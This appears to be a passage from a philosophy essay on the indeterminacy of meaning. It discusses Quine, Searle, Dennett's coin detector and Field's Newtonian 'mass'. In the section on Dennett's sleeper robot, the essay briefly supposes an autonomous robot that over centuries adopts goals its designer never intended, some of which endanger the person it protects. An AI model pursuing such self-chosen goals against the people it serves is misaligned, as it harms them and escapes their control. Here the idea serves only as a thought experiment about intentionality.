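We can show this in the small world of Flopsy, the hutch and the carrot by adding a speaker, Ann, and the expressions she uses. The proxy function still maps Flopsy to the hutch, the hutch to the carrot and the carrot to Flopsy. It maps Ann to herself and each of her expressions to itself. "Refers to" and "mean" are predicates like "is in", so we reassign them by the same rule, replacing every object with its proxy.

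| What Ann says | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "refers to" | links the name "Flopsy" to Flopsy | links the name "Flopsy" to the hutch |
| "I mean" | links Ann and the name "Flopsy" to Flopsy | links Ann and the name "Flopsy" to the hutch |
| "'Flopsy' refers to Flopsy" | true | true |
| "By 'Flopsy' I mean Flopsy" | true | true |
| "By 'Flopsy' I mean the hutch" | false | false |

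On the new interpretation, the last word of "By 'Flopsy' I mean Flopsy" refers to the hutch, but the sentence is still true because "mean" now links Ann and the name to the hutch. "By 'Flopsy' I mean the hutch" is false because "the hutch" now refers to the carrot, and the reassigned "mean" does not link the name to the carrot. So if Ann insists, "I mean Flopsy, and not the hutch," she speaks truly on both interpretations.

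The new interpretation is also internally consistent. Under it, "refers to" links each of Ann's expressions to exactly the thing the interpretation assigns to that expression. If we interpret Ann this way, we will never find her describing her own words incorrectly.

Quine's remark that reference is trivial at home makes the same point. George quotes the full version, in which "rabbit" denotes rabbits "(whatever they are)". A speaker could even adopt a new home language and discover that the old word "rabbit" translates into it as "cabbage". George says that if we then asked what the speaker meant by "cabbage", the reply would be "Cabbages, of course!" The speaker can answer as readily as before because the answer takes no investigation.

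A person can sometimes say correctly what a word refers to without understanding the word. Someone who has never learned that a quaich is a Scottish drinking cup can correctly say that "quaich" refers to quaiches.

Searle could object that Ann's word "mean" stands for a real relation between her and a rabbit, and that nobody is entitled to reassign it. If there is such a relation, then, as with Lewis's point about causes, a correct interpretation has to respect it and not just make Ann's sentence about it true. The new interpretation would then be wrong, so the reply to Searle doesn't prove that step 4 is false. But the reply removes the most obvious support for step 4, because Ann would sincerely and truly say "I mean Flopsy" whether or not there was any such relation.

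### Taking words at face value

Searle expected Quine's followers to appeal to their mother tongue, and argued that a consistent behaviourist cannot do so. He reasoned that if behaviour is all there is to meaning, one's own language is as indeterminate as anyone else's. He wrote that the mother tongue's face value is "counterfeit" if it suggests a difference between meaning rabbits and meaning rabbit stages that is not found in behaviour.

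Gregory answers that there can be a counterfeit only where there is something genuine to imitate, so Searle has assumed the definite meanings he set out to defend. On Gregory's account, taking words at face value is just using them. A hunter whose companion asks for a couple of rabbits does not ask whether to spear a rabbit, a rabbit stage or an undetached rabbit part. People ask what someone means when conversation breaks down and stop asking when other words get it going again, and nobody has to find a definite meaning attached to the word. According to Gregory, Searle looks inward and finds only his disposition to translate English into English word for word, which he mistakes for knowledge of a definite meaning.

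Quine also explained how to construct a rival to the word-for-word translation of English into English. In a passage that Hossein Khani quotes, he suggests translating English into a foreign language by one manual and back by another, which gives a perverse but workable translation. A behaviourist who accepts this can still take the mother tongue at face value, because choosing the convenient manual does not imply that it is the only correct one. Searle's complaint does apply to anyone who exempts the mother tongue from indeterminacy. Hossein Khani thinks that Peter Hylton, a defender of Quine, comes close to this in saying that no issue of indeterminacy arises while we are simply using our language. Quine wrote only that we end the regress "in practice".

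Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, doubts that there is much indeterminacy but explains how people could fail to notice it. Small children have few sentences, nearly all tied to things in plain view, and only one way of translating them works. As the language grows, other translations may become possible, but by then everyone is using one that developed from the original. Since it still works, nobody has a reason to start over with a different one. If so, people would feel sure of the usual interpretation even if others were just as good.

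Gregory accepts Searle's claim to know what he means, writing, "Of course he knows what he is saying." Cheng (2005), in *Must We Know What We Mean?*, likewise argues that Quine's thesis is tenable even if we know what we mean, and divides it into an *immanent* and a *transcendent* indeterminacy. Quine called a notion immanent if it is defined for one language, and transcendent if it applies to languages generally. So an English speaker who asks in English what "rabbit" refers to can correctly answer "rabbits", but there may still be no single way that every correct account of the speaker's language, in whatever terms, must interpret the word. Everyday knowledge of what one means requires only the answer in English.

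We still have to explain why Searle can know what he means without observing himself, while everyone else has to observe him. Hossein Khani borrows an explanation from P. F. Strawson. Part of learning words such as "believe" and "mean" is learning to apply them to other people by watching what they do, and to oneself without watching anything. Speakers can have this practice whether or not contents are determinate. Davidson objected that it is odd to trust claims made without evidence more than claims made with it. Hossein Khani replies that speakers treat self-ascriptions as reliable by default. This describes the practice accurately, but it does not explain why the self-ascriptions should be correct.

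### Burge's self-verifying judgments

Tyler Burge gave an explanation for some self-ascriptions in "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988). Consider the judgment "I am thinking that writing requires concentration." Anyone who makes this judgment is thereby thinking that writing requires concentration, so the judgment is true whenever someone makes it. Burge called such judgments self-verifying. The judgment "It is raining" is not self-verifying, because a person can make it when the sky is clear.

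Burge believed that what people think depends partly on their surroundings, and he wanted to show that they can know their thoughts anyway, not to defend indeterminacy. Someone who grew up on a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up would think about that liquid, not about water, although nothing would seem different to them. The judgment "I am thinking that water is wet" would be correct both there and on Earth, because its content would vary with that of the thought it reports. A person could be right about the thought without being able to tell which of the two thoughts it was.

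The same structure works even if the content is indeterminate. Suppose no fact settles whether a person's thought that rabbits have tails is about rabbits or about their proxies. The judgment "I am thinking that rabbits have tails" contains that thought and inherits its content. Any interpretation that changes what the thought is about makes the same change within the judgment, so the judgment is true on every correct interpretation. A photocopy of a smudged page likewise matches the original even where nobody could say which letter the smudge was meant to be.

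This extends the reply from words to thoughts. Searle might have said that he was talking about his thought, which he knows directly, and not about the English word "rabbit". If he knows it by a judgment of Burge's kind, the judgment is certain to be correct, but its correctness is no evidence that the thought's content is determinate.

The judgment "My thought is about rabbits, and an interpretation on which it is about anything else would be wrong" adds a claim to the thought it reports, since a person can think that rabbits have tails without thinking anything about interpretations. The added claim is not self-verifying, and Searle needs it for step 4. He can be certain that he is thinking about rabbits, in the sense that Burge's argument guarantees, and still be wrong that a fact excludes the rival interpretations.

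### A difference between two thoughts

Searle's best reply is that all this concerns self-ascriptions, and his evidence isn't one. He accuses Quine of denying "distinctions that we know from our own case are valid". Searle can think of the animal on the lawn, which was there yesterday, and then think of the brief stage of it that is there now. He grasps the difference between the two thoughts in having them, without inferring it from a sentence such as "I mean rabbits". He also knows more than someone who can say only that "quaich" refers to quaiches.

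Georgalis develops Searle's account of aboutness in *First-Person Intentionality* and gives an example that illustrates this rejoinder. A lecturer draws a diagram of the battle of Borodino, with Xs for Napoleon's troops and Os for those of the Russian commander Kutuzov. It would make no sense to ask how the lecturer knows that the Xs stand for Napoleon's troops. To consider what Kutuzov would have done in Napoleon's position, the lecturer then lets the Xs stand for Kutuzov's troops. The diagram has not changed, but the lecturer knows what the Xs now represent. According to Georgalis, this knowledge involves no inference and requires no second thought about the first.

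If Georgalis is right, an account of judgments about thoughts leaves out the most basic way people know what they are thinking. Gregory's explanation also looks incomplete, because a disposition to translate "rabbit" as "rabbit" might explain why Searle says what he does about the word, but the lecturer's change of mind about the Xs involves no translation.

But Quine and Davidson can accept that a speaker grasps a difference between two thoughts, because every interpretation that fits the speaker has to preserve that difference.

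The lecturer's certainty about the Xs does not help to choose between interpretations either. The Xs stand for Napoleon's troops because the lecturer intends them to. Georgalis makes the same point about a mental image of one's grandmother, which is of her even if it looks more like a neighbour, because one formed it as an image of her. A mistake is impossible in these cases because the intention determines what the mark or image represents. If it is indeterminate what the intention is about, then what the Xs and the image represent is indeterminate in the same way, and a mistake is still impossible.

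Searle can insist that he grasps more than a difference, namely what each thought is about. It would be unfair to dismiss him because a critic can use a proxy function to reinterpret whatever words he uses to say what that is, since nobody can describe any evidence without words. Georgalis maintains that critics must at least temporarily take up the first-person point of view themselves, because what the thinker knows can't be observed from outside. Quine would have refused to count such knowledge as evidence about meaning. At this point the two sides are no longer giving each other reasons, because Searle needs evidence that is not public, and Quine's restriction to public evidence was the assumption that Searle set out to refute.

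Searle also attacks Davidson, who allowed for mental states and built his theory on what speakers believe, but held that anything that fixes meaning must be available to an interpreter. According to *Objections to Quine and Davidson*, Searle regards the inscrutability of reference as a reductio of this requirement too. That argument again needs step 4, which Davidson can reject without denying that people have beliefs or know what they believe.

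Someone who doubts step 4 can still use the earlier part of Searle's case. Quine's story about the linguist leads to indeterminacy only if nothing besides behaviour helps fix what people mean.

To support step 4 by introspection, Searle would have to find something that favours one interpretation of a single thought over another. His examples always compare two thoughts, one about a rabbit and another about a rabbit stage. But Quine's rival interpretations are of the same thought, so there is no second thought to compare it with. If anything in the thinker's mind excludes the wrong interpretations, it must belong to that thought, perhaps as part of what it is like to think it, as Terence Horgan and John Tienson believe.

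## Dennett's coin detector and the denial of original intentionality

To answer Quine, Searle needed to find something within a single thought that rules out wrong interpretations of it. Daniel Dennett argued that no such thing exists. In his view a thought, much like a word on paper, gets its meaning from its place in a wider system of uses and purposes.

The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon only because people with beliefs about Napoleon use them to communicate. Aboutness that comes from people in this way is called *derived intentionality*. A state has *original intentionality* if its aboutness doesn't come from anyone's intentions or interpretations, and human thoughts seem to be the obvious example. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay 2006) explains that an influential argument against thinking computers relies on this distinction.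 According to that argument, a computer's states mean only what its programmer made them mean. Most opponents reply that a computer's intentionality need not be derived. Dennett accepted that it is derived and said that ours is too.

### A vending machine goes to Panama

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe an American soft-drink machine with a device, the *two-bitser*, that accepts US quarters and rejects other objects. When a quarter drops in, the device enters a physical state, Q, which we might describe as meaning "US quarter here now". Metal slugs of a certain kind, K, also put it into state Q, and we call those cases mistakes.

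The mechanism does not make accepting slugs a mistake, since the laws of physics explain the detector's response to slugs just as they explain its response to quarters. We could equally call the device a detector of quarters-or-slugs, and then it would be correct to accept either. It is a quarter detector only because its designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters.

Suppose someone now installs the machine in Panama. The quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have a different design stamped on them, but American mints struck them from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine cannot tell the two apart. The new owners want quarter-balboas. All three objects still produce the same physical state, but the mistakes are different:

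| Object inserted | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | correct | mistaken |
| Quarter-balboa | mistaken | correct |
| Slug of kind K | mistaken | mistaken |

Dennett thinks that the meaning of the machine's first response in Panama depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, it correctly identifies the first one it accepts, even if a counter inside still shows ten years of American coins. If it arrived by accident, its responses mean nothing until somebody puts it to work. An engineer who took this machine apart could not distinguish it from one that the Panamanian government had ordered for its own coins.

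Hardly anyone would insist on a hidden fact about what Q really means. The controversial step is to apply the same rules to people. Jones looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose we move him to a planet with "schmorses", animals that the locals call "horses" and that only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell from horses. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe he is seeing a horse, or rightly believe he is seeing a schmorse? Searle, Burge, Fodor and others hold that there is a fact about Jones's state of mind, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett treats the question like the one about the machine's first day in Panama.

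### The robot and its sleeper

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, tries to close the gap between a vending machine and a person, which may seem too different to compare usefully. He imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can only get there by sleeping in a capsule for about four hundred years. The capsule will need energy and protection long after the sleeper's family has died. A fixed site with good supplies might work, as it does for a plant, but the sleeper could not leave if conditions got worse. The alternative is to put the capsule inside a large robot that can move around, find fuel and avoid danger.

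The sleeper cannot give orders or foresee what the robot will meet, so the robot must be able to make its own plans. Other people's robots will compete for the same fuel, and the sleeper's robot will have to work out when to cooperate with them. Over the centuries it may adopt goals that the sleeper never considered, including some that put the sleeper at risk.

We would naturally say that such a robot has beliefs and desires. But anyone who thinks that artifacts have only derived intentionality must say that its states borrow their meaning from the sleeper's wish to survive. Dennett then cites the biologist Richard Dawkins's argument that we are "survival machines" for our genes. Genes cannot perceive or plan, but those that built bodies able to do so left more copies. If the robot's intentionality is derived because the robot exists to preserve the sleeper, then ours is also derived, because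 our bodies evolved to preserve our genes. Dennett concludes that a remembered shopping list is no more intrinsically about groceries than one on paper. He told the robot story again in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995).

The story makes it hard to treat the robot and ourselves differently, but it does not show whether we should change our view of the robot or our view of ourselves. Someone impressed by the robot's four centuries of planning and bargaining could decide that it had acquired original intentionality.

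### No text to consult

People who disagree about what a vending machine is for can ask its owners, but biologists can't ask natural selection what a trait is for. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, compares biologists to the scholars who studied the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. The scholars concluded that it modelled the motions of the planets because it would have done so accurately. Biologists likewise work out what a trait is for by asking what it would be good at. If two answers are equally well supported, no blueprint exists to decide between them, and Dennett says there is then no fact about which is right. He thinks the same is true of meaning, because what a state means depends on what it is for.

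Dennett also gives an example with a human word. The members of a tribe say "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas that they sometimes meet in their marshes, and which so far has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another gaseous hydrocarbon, and they call it "glug" too. They are wrong if the word means methane, but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have done or are disposed to do favours either meaning. Methane and gaseous hydrocarbons are both natural kinds, so that doesn't favour either meaning. If the visitor teaches them chemistry, they will have to settle on a meaning, but Dennett sees no reason to think that they had already settled on one.

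Dennett concludes that people have no guaranteed access to deeper facts that fix the meanings of their thoughts, and that "there are no such deeper facts", for people or for machines. A deeper fact would make one interpretation correct even if a rival fitted everything about the person's behaviour, circumstances and functions equally well.

Interpretations still have to pass tests, and Dennett expected that rivals would hardly ever pass them all, just as a codebreaker who finds one sensible reading of a long message can assume that there isn't another. So he could agree that people usually do think about the things they seem to be thinking about. But collecting more of a speaker's behaviour can't rule out a reinterpretation by proxy function, which fits all of it. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, complains that Dennett wavers over how far indeterminacy extends. If Quine's reasons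 are good, translation is always indeterminate, whereas Dennett's own examples involve unusual circumstances.

### Patterns that are really there

If nothing deeper fixes the contents of beliefs, beliefs might seem to be fictions. Dennett wanted a position between two views of belief, which he contrasts in *True Believers*. On one, whether someone has a particular belief is an objective matter about what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. On the other, it is more like whether they have style.

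In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses a picture made of 900 dots to explain what makes a pattern real. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, giving five black bars, but some dots are the wrong colour. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits of information. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. In the same way, we can predict that a neighbour who wants milk and believes the shop sells it will go there, without tracking every cell in the neighbour's brain. Such predictions sometimes fail, but they work often enough for Dennett to call the belief and the desire real.

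Two short descriptions can fit the same data and disagree about which dots are errors. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat the failed prediction as noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. If both predict equally well over the long run, and neither can find a pattern in their failures, Dennett thinks no further fact makes one of them right about what Ella believed.

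This is why he rejected Davidson's comparison with temperature scales, which never lead to different predictions.

Dennett admits that a close look at what was happening in Ella just before she acted would favour Brown. He answers that this would mean giving up interpretation for a more detailed kind of explanation, and that both interpreters had agreed to ignore such details. But if beliefs are states of the brain, as Fodor held, those details are evidence about what Ella believed all along. Dennett acknowledges that his claim depends on rejecting Fodor's view, saying that this kind of indeterminacy is possible *if* Fodor is wrong. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test for real patterns, on which a short program could compute a good interpretation of a physical system. This would count against contrived interpretations, but it would not settle whether Brown or Jones was right if their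 methods were equally simple.

### Why people seem to have inside knowledge

Dennett also tries to explain why people think they know their own meanings from the inside. If we can't make out an item on somebody's shopping list, we ask the person who wrote it. This nearly always works, so, he says, we come to think an author can always supply the true meaning.

While umpiring a baseball game, Dennett once jerked his thumb up to signal that a runner was out and at the same moment shouted "SAFE!" The players demanded to know which he had meant, and he couldn't tell. He settled on "safe" because he had more practice at speaking than at hand signals, and anyone else could have reasoned the same way. Finding the intention written in his brain in some inner language might not have settled the question, because someone would have had to interpret that writing too, and it might have contained both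 intentions.

The story shows that an author can lack authority about what he meant. It is weak evidence against felt determinacy, because Dennett did not feel sure of what he had meant, whereas people who think about rabbits do feel sure.

Dennett's other suggestion, that putting thoughts into words creates "an appearance of definiteness and precision", applies to them as well. Brain activity is complicated and varies by degrees, but a speaker has to express it in separate words, and either says "rabbit" or doesn't. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, develops the idea by arguing that "she believes that rabbits have tails" describes a belief without specifying its exact content, much as a sentence can describe a face. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, Dennett calls our conviction that we deal directly with meanings a benign "user-illusion". The term comes from computing,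 where folders on a screen let people work without knowing anything about the electronics.

This is a hypothesis about how felt determinacy arises, and Dennett offers no experiment to support it. If words create the impression, wordless thoughts should seem less definite to the people who have them.

### Borrowed from what?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa answered a later version of the argument, Dennett's "The Myth of Original Intentionality" (1990). They found four claims in it: that people lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. In their view, Dennett establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The third claim also conflicts with the first two, which depend on the distinction it denies.

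Adams and Aizawa count content as derived only if it depends on something that already has content. The two-bitser's content is derived because it depends on the thoughts the device's owners have about quarters. Natural selection has no thoughts or other content, so if it gave human thoughts their content, that content is original on this definition.

Dennett could reply that the intentionality of natural selection is, as he put it, "just as real" as ours and only harder to see because selection works so slowly. But selection doesn't represent anything, so this stretches the word "intentionality". His better reply is that he only needed to deny that a state can mean something regardless of its history and surroundings. The Panama example supports that denial. But Burge agrees with it, having argued that what people think depends on whether they grew up with water, and he still believes in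 original intentionality.

Nanay argues that the comparison between programmers and natural selection fails for biological reasons. According to the philosopher Elliott Sober, selection only eliminates. If an animal inherits a useful trait that first appeared in its mother through a mutation, the mutation and the inheritance explain why the animal has the trait. Whether an uncle without the trait died young makes no difference. If Sober is right, selection does not explain why anybody has a mind, so nobody's intentionality derives from selection. Nanay grants that other philosophers dispute Sober's view, and that selection might still explain why minds are common in a population, which would be enough for Dennett.

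Nanay's second objection is that an outside explanation doesn't make something derived. A shirt may be white partly because its owner avoided spilling coffee on it, but we wouldn't call its colour derived. Nanay thinks content is derived only if the design is enough to explain the function, as it is with a corkscrew. A heart pumps blood because selection favoured *earlier* hearts that did, so we also need to know what makes this organ the same type as those. We can't say that it has the same function, because that is what we are trying to explain. We can't use shape either, since fish hearts differ from ours and some hearts are malformed. Common descent is too broad, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg have a common origin. We could limit the comparison to recent ancestors, but Nanay argues that how far back "recent" goes depends on what selection favoured the trait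 for, so the explanation would again rely on function.

The last step is doubtful. We can state what selection favoured in an eagle's ancestors, which is a historical fact about them, without mentioning the function of this eagle's wing. Even if Nanay is right, the objection removes one possible source of definite content, and Dennett's opponents would still have to supply another to restore determinacy.

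Searle objected that the analogy leaves out consciousness. He thought that only beings capable of consciousness have intentionality of their own, and that we speak of a vending machine's "perceptions" only figuratively. Williams and Barwich say Dennett is commonly accused of ignoring obvious first-person intuitions, and they see some truth in the accusation. Dennett openly denied that such intuitions have a special status.

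But he can answer without that denial. Jones is conscious, but his experience at the window is the same whether the animal is a horse or a schmorse. The tribe's experience of marsh gas likewise doesn't distinguish methane from hydrocarbons in general. So consciousness doesn't settle what the thoughts in Dennett's own examples are about. It could still do so in other cases, if Horgan and Tienson are right that thinking of a rabbit feels different from thinking of its undetached parts.

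### Does the coin detector show indeterminacy or assume it?

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees that there is some indeterminacy in thought, and that if no evidence could settle which of two things an animal believes, there is no fact about it. But he finds three flaws in the vending machine example. First, the example depends on what the machine's owners want from it now, not on how it originated. Evolution concerns an animal's origins, so it could not change what an animal's state means halfway through its life. Second, the machine is so simple that we can say it never makes errors, without having to say the same about animals. Third, the machine has no goal, since it does nothing to obtain coins, whereas even a thermostat acts in ways that bring about a certain temperature.

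Bennett also denies that we need to appeal to evolution to identify mistakes. An animal that snaps at flies may sometimes catch a piece of bark blown past by the wind. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may just be after small dark things. To decide, Dennett would ask what evolution selected the snapping for, while Bennett would look at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it probably wants flies and snapped at the bark by mistake. People attributed beliefs to animals and to each other long before anyone had heard of evolution.

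Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replies that he made the machine simple on purpose, so that everyone would agree there is no deep fact about its errors. He then challenges believers in deeper facts to say which feature of a more complicated case allows them to treat it differently. This is a fair use of the example, but it does not prove that there are no deeper facts. Bennett's animal example partly meets the challenge, because richer behaviour can settle what the machine's behaviour leaves open. Dennett can welcome that result, since facts about behaviour are not deeper facts. But it means that indeterminacy in a coin detector is poor evidence of indeterminacy in a person.

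Bennett also could not see what justified the word "hence" in Dennett's move from "derived" to "indeterminate". In the United States, state Q's meaning is derived but definite, because the owners definitely want quarters. Derived content can therefore be as definite as its source. To get from derived to indeterminate content, Dennett needs the further claim that the purposes of natural selection are unsettled.

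Millikan disputes that claim. Dennett counts her as an ally against original intentionality, and she agrees that evolution and learning give thoughts their contents. But she warns that losing evidence about the past does not make the past indefinite. If a mechanism spread because it helped animals catch flies, that remains true even if no biologist could ever find out. She adds that Quine's indeterminacy depends on compensating changes within a web of connected beliefs, and natural selection involves no such web. The purposes that result from selection can be vague. For example, there may be no exact answer to whether a frog's eye detects flies, food or certain proteins. She regards such problems as local and expects most human thoughts to be fairly definite.

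Her account does exclude some interpretations. A frog's eye does not detect moving black specks as such, because specks do not help a frog survive. But White's objection to functional theories still applies, so even with a complete record of evolution, we could not tell whether an animal's ancestors evolved to detect rabbits or undetached rabbit parts.

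## Concepts that are indeterminate in some cases, and whether all of them are

Someone can reject Quine's conclusion about rabbits and still accept that a few concepts have no definite content. Such indeterminacy is *local* because it leaves other contents definite, whereas Quine's is *global* because it affects nearly everything anyone thinks. Dennett's invented tribe, with its word "glug" for marsh gas, is a local case. The best-known real example comes from the history of physics.

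### Newton's "mass"

For more than two centuries after Newton, physicists used "mass" for what they took to be a single quantity. They believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, no quantity fits both beliefs. A body's *rest mass* is the same for every observer, but its momentum is not its rest mass times its velocity. Its momentum is its *relativistic mass* times its velocity, but relativistic mass depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer.

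Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* quotes the formula for relativistic mass from one of Einstein's letters: M = m/√(1 − v²/c²), where m is the rest mass, v the body's speed and c the speed of light. Suppose a body with rest mass 1 kg passes an observer at 0.6c. Then v²/c² is 0.36, the square root of 1 − 0.36 is 0.8, and the relativistic mass is 1/0.8, or 1.25 kg. With speeds measured as fractions of c, the body's momentum is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, whereas rest mass times velocity would give only 0.6.

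Newtonians had no reason to distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass, which differ by about half a billionth of a gram for a one-kilogram cannonball flying at 300 metres per second. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that there is no fact about which of the two quantities the Newtonians' word "mass" referred to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as less sweeping than Davidson's position, since Field's claim concerns particular terms.

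On Field's account, "mass" *partially denotes* both rest mass and relativistic mass, and fully denotes neither. Frost-Arnold and Beebe's *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language* gives his rule for sentences containing such a word. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Mass" has two admissible readings, and each gives the word one meaning throughout the sentence. The table applies the rule to the fast-moving body.

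| What a Newtonian might say | Read as rest mass (1 kg) | Read as relativistic mass (1.25 kg) | Field's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Its momentum is its mass times its velocity" | false | true | neither |
| "Its mass is the same for every observer" | true | false | neither |
| "Its momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same for every observer" | false | false | false |
| "Its mass is more than half a kilogram" | true | true | true |
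| "Its mass is two kilograms" | false | false | false |

Neither of the first two sentences is false, but joining them with "and" makes a false sentence, because no single quantity makes both true. Field can therefore say that Newton's theory was false but that Newtonians still stated many truths about mass.

Physicists now usually use "mass" to mean rest mass, but this doesn't show that Newtonians meant rest mass all along. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that the use of relativistic mass had been declining for about fifteen years. Einstein, in the letter that Petkov quotes, called it "not proper" to speak of a moving body's mass M. But according to Brown, the physicists were arguing about which definition would be most logical and least confusing to beginners. Those reasons for choosing a meaning aren't evidence of what Newton had already meant.

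A more serious alternative is that Newtonians meant one definite quantity that does not exist. The astronomers who looked for Vulcan, a supposed planet between Mercury and the Sun, knew what they were looking for, although it did not exist. If "mass" was like "Vulcan", its content was determinate and the Newtonians' impression that they meant one thing was correct. But then even their statement that the Sun has more mass than the Earth was not true, although it is true on both of Field's readings. That is a good reason to prefer Field's account, though someone could reply that such statements were useful approximations and never quite true.

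### One name for two ants

People can also be confused about things in plain view. In an example by the philosopher Joseph Camp, which Frost-Arnold and Beebe retell, Fred buys an ant colony from a pet shop, whose owner tells him that every colony has many small ants and only one big one. Fred decides to call the big ant "Charley". His colony has two big ants, A and B, but Fred never notices.

By Field's rule, Fred is right that Charley is an ant, because A and B are both ants. If he said that Charley weighed more than 100 kilograms, he would be wrong whether "Charley" refers to A or to B. "Charley is eating" is neither true nor false when A is eating and B is not.

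Another possibility is that each of Fred's thoughts is about whichever ant prompted it. If he is watching A when he thinks that Charley is eating, he is thinking about A. Many of his thoughts would then be determinate, but he would sometimes commit a fallacy by reasoning in a way that would be faultless if he had only one ant. Suppose that yesterday he saw A eat a grape and B eat a raisin, and he infers that Charley ate both. Each premise is true of the ant that prompted it, but neither ant ate both. The proposal also doesn't help when Fred lies in bed wondering whether Charley is asleep, since neither ant is then a better candidate than the other.

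Camp (2002) concludes that Fred's thoughts about Charley, even the thought that Charley is an ant, are neither true nor false, although his reasoning with them can be valid. Camp argues that fairness to Fred requires us to count his arguments as good, and that they would be bad under the usual ways of assigning truth values. MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, is inclined to accept Camp's conclusion but not his argument, because we can excuse a person for a bad argument without calling it good. He thinks Fred's arguments are valid because of how Fred's mind is organised, with information from two ants in one mental file. A further option is that the name "Charley" fails to refer at all. Radulescu (2026) allows that someone who takes two people for one may be less able to refer to either.

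Frost-Arnold and Beebe gave the story to 214 undergraduates and asked them whether sentences such as "Charley is an ant" and "Charley is Ant A" were true, false, both or neither. The students generally treated "Charley" as a name that can refer to one or both of the ants, which counts against total reference failure as an account of ordinary usage. But the students knew from the story that there were two ants, so their answers show how people apply "true" and "refers" to someone else's confusion and can't show what Fred was thinking.

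If Field or Camp is right, or if the name "Charley" fails to refer, Fred's thoughts about Charley are not about any one ant, though Fred would insist that they are. He could not discover his mistake by going through his beliefs about Charley because, as Camp argues, being confused is not the same as believing something false. Fred can't even believe that Ant A is Ant B, the obvious candidate for a false belief, because he has no way of thinking about the two ants separately.

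### The islanders and the aircraft

Fred could settle the matter by counting his ants, but the speakers in a story by the philosopher Mark Wilson seem to have overlooked nothing they could have checked. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* uses Henry Jackman's 1999 adaptation of the story. The people of an isolated island use the word "ave" for the birds there, which are the only things they have ever seen fly. They believe that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly.

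An islander called Edwin sees an aircraft fly over and land. He calls it an ave, and still does after he finds that it isn't alive. He decides that he was wrong to think all aves are living things, and that by "ave" he had always meant a flying thing. In another version of the story, Edwin first comes across the aircraft after it has crashed, and he takes it for a kind of house. This Edwin thinks he had always meant a bird by "ave", and would say that his mistake was to think only aves could fly.

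Until the aircraft arrives, Edwin is the same in both versions. He has seen the same birds and has the same beliefs and habits. Afterwards he is sure he has not changed the meaning of his word, but he gives a different account of that meaning in each version.

Jackman thinks Edwin can be right both times, because what people mean now depends partly on what they later do. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* rejects this because Edwin would need a standing belief about birds that already covered events he could not foresee. If Jackman is right, Edwin's earlier thoughts were determinate, but only because of a later event that he could not have sensed beforehand. If Jackman is wrong, there may have been no fact about whether Edwin meant birds or flying things, or he may have meant one of them all along and, in one version of the story, changed the meaning of his word without noticing.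 On each of these accounts, Edwin cannot tell from his confidence what he had meant.

### From some concepts to all of them

Fred and Edwin are invented, but their situations are ordinary, since everyone has mistaken one person for another. Nothing suggests that Newtonian physicists felt less sure of what they meant by "mass" than of what they meant by "length". If Field is right about them, a thought can feel determinate even when it has no definite content.

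This weakens felt determinacy as evidence in other cases too. An impression supports a conclusion only if people are more likely to have it when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Suppose everyone whose thought is definite has the impression that it is, and nine in ten people whose thought is indefinite have the same impression. If we start out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely, the impression should make us only about 53 per cent confident that the thought is definite. These figures are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. Dennett's confusion on the baseball field suggests that people do sometimes notice that they meant nothing definite, at least when they have both alternatives in mind.

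Pautz raises a related problem for Horgan and Graham, who call determinacy obvious. He imagines people with the same bodies, behaviour and sensory experiences as ours but no cognitive phenomenology. These people would say, as Horgan and Graham do, that thought is generally determinate. They would be wrong according to Horgan and Graham's theory, on which thought is generally determinate only if there is cognitive phenomenology. So even on that theory, people can judge by introspection that their thought is determinate when it isn't.

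These considerations make the feeling of determinacy a poor guarantee that "rabbit" is determinate, but they don't make it indeterminate. Philosophers picked the few bad cases because something had gone wrong with them, so they aren't a representative sample of concepts. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, gives a reason to think such cases are uncommon in science. Nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions define a term and which are further claims about the thing defined, but he argues that this imprecision doesn't normally make the term's reference indeterminate. As long as the competing definitions all pick out the same thing, nobody has to choose between them. "Mass" became a problem because Newtonian assumptions about it turned out to fit two different quantities.

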